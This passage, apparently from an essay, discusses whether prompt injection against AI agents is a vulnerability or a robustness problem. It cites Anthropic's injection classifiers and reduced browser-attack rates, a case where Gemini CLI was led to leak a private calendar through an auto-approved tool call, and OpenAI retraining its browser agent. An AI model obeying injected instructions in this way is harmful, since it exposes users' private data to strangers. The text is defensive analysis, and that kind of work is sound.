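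Anthropic checks incoming content for injected instructions and uses a separate classifier to block dangerous actions. It reports that improved safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 8.0% to 1.4%. A classifier can make mistakes, so it offers less certainty than a fixed rule, such as one that bars the agent from emailing anyone outside the company.

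### A clear violation with a learned cause

People can disagree about whether a mislabelled panda breaks any rule, but the calendar theft is a much clearer case because the calendar's owner never agreed to share it with a stranger. By CERT/CC's definition, Gemini CLI had a vulnerability in that configuration. MITRE also lists prompt injection in CWE-1039, alongside altered road signs.

NVIDIA argues that the fault usually lies in the application, which is partly true here because the application approved the tool call automatically. But the model's behaviour matters too, and OpenAI responded to the attacks on its browser agent partly by retraining the model.

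These repairs differ in how certain they are. A vendor can restore the confirmation request and check that it appears every time. After retraining the model, the vendor can only measure how often it still follows injected instructions, which is a robustness test. So even a vendor that reports the problem as a vulnerability needs robustness research to know how much of it remains.
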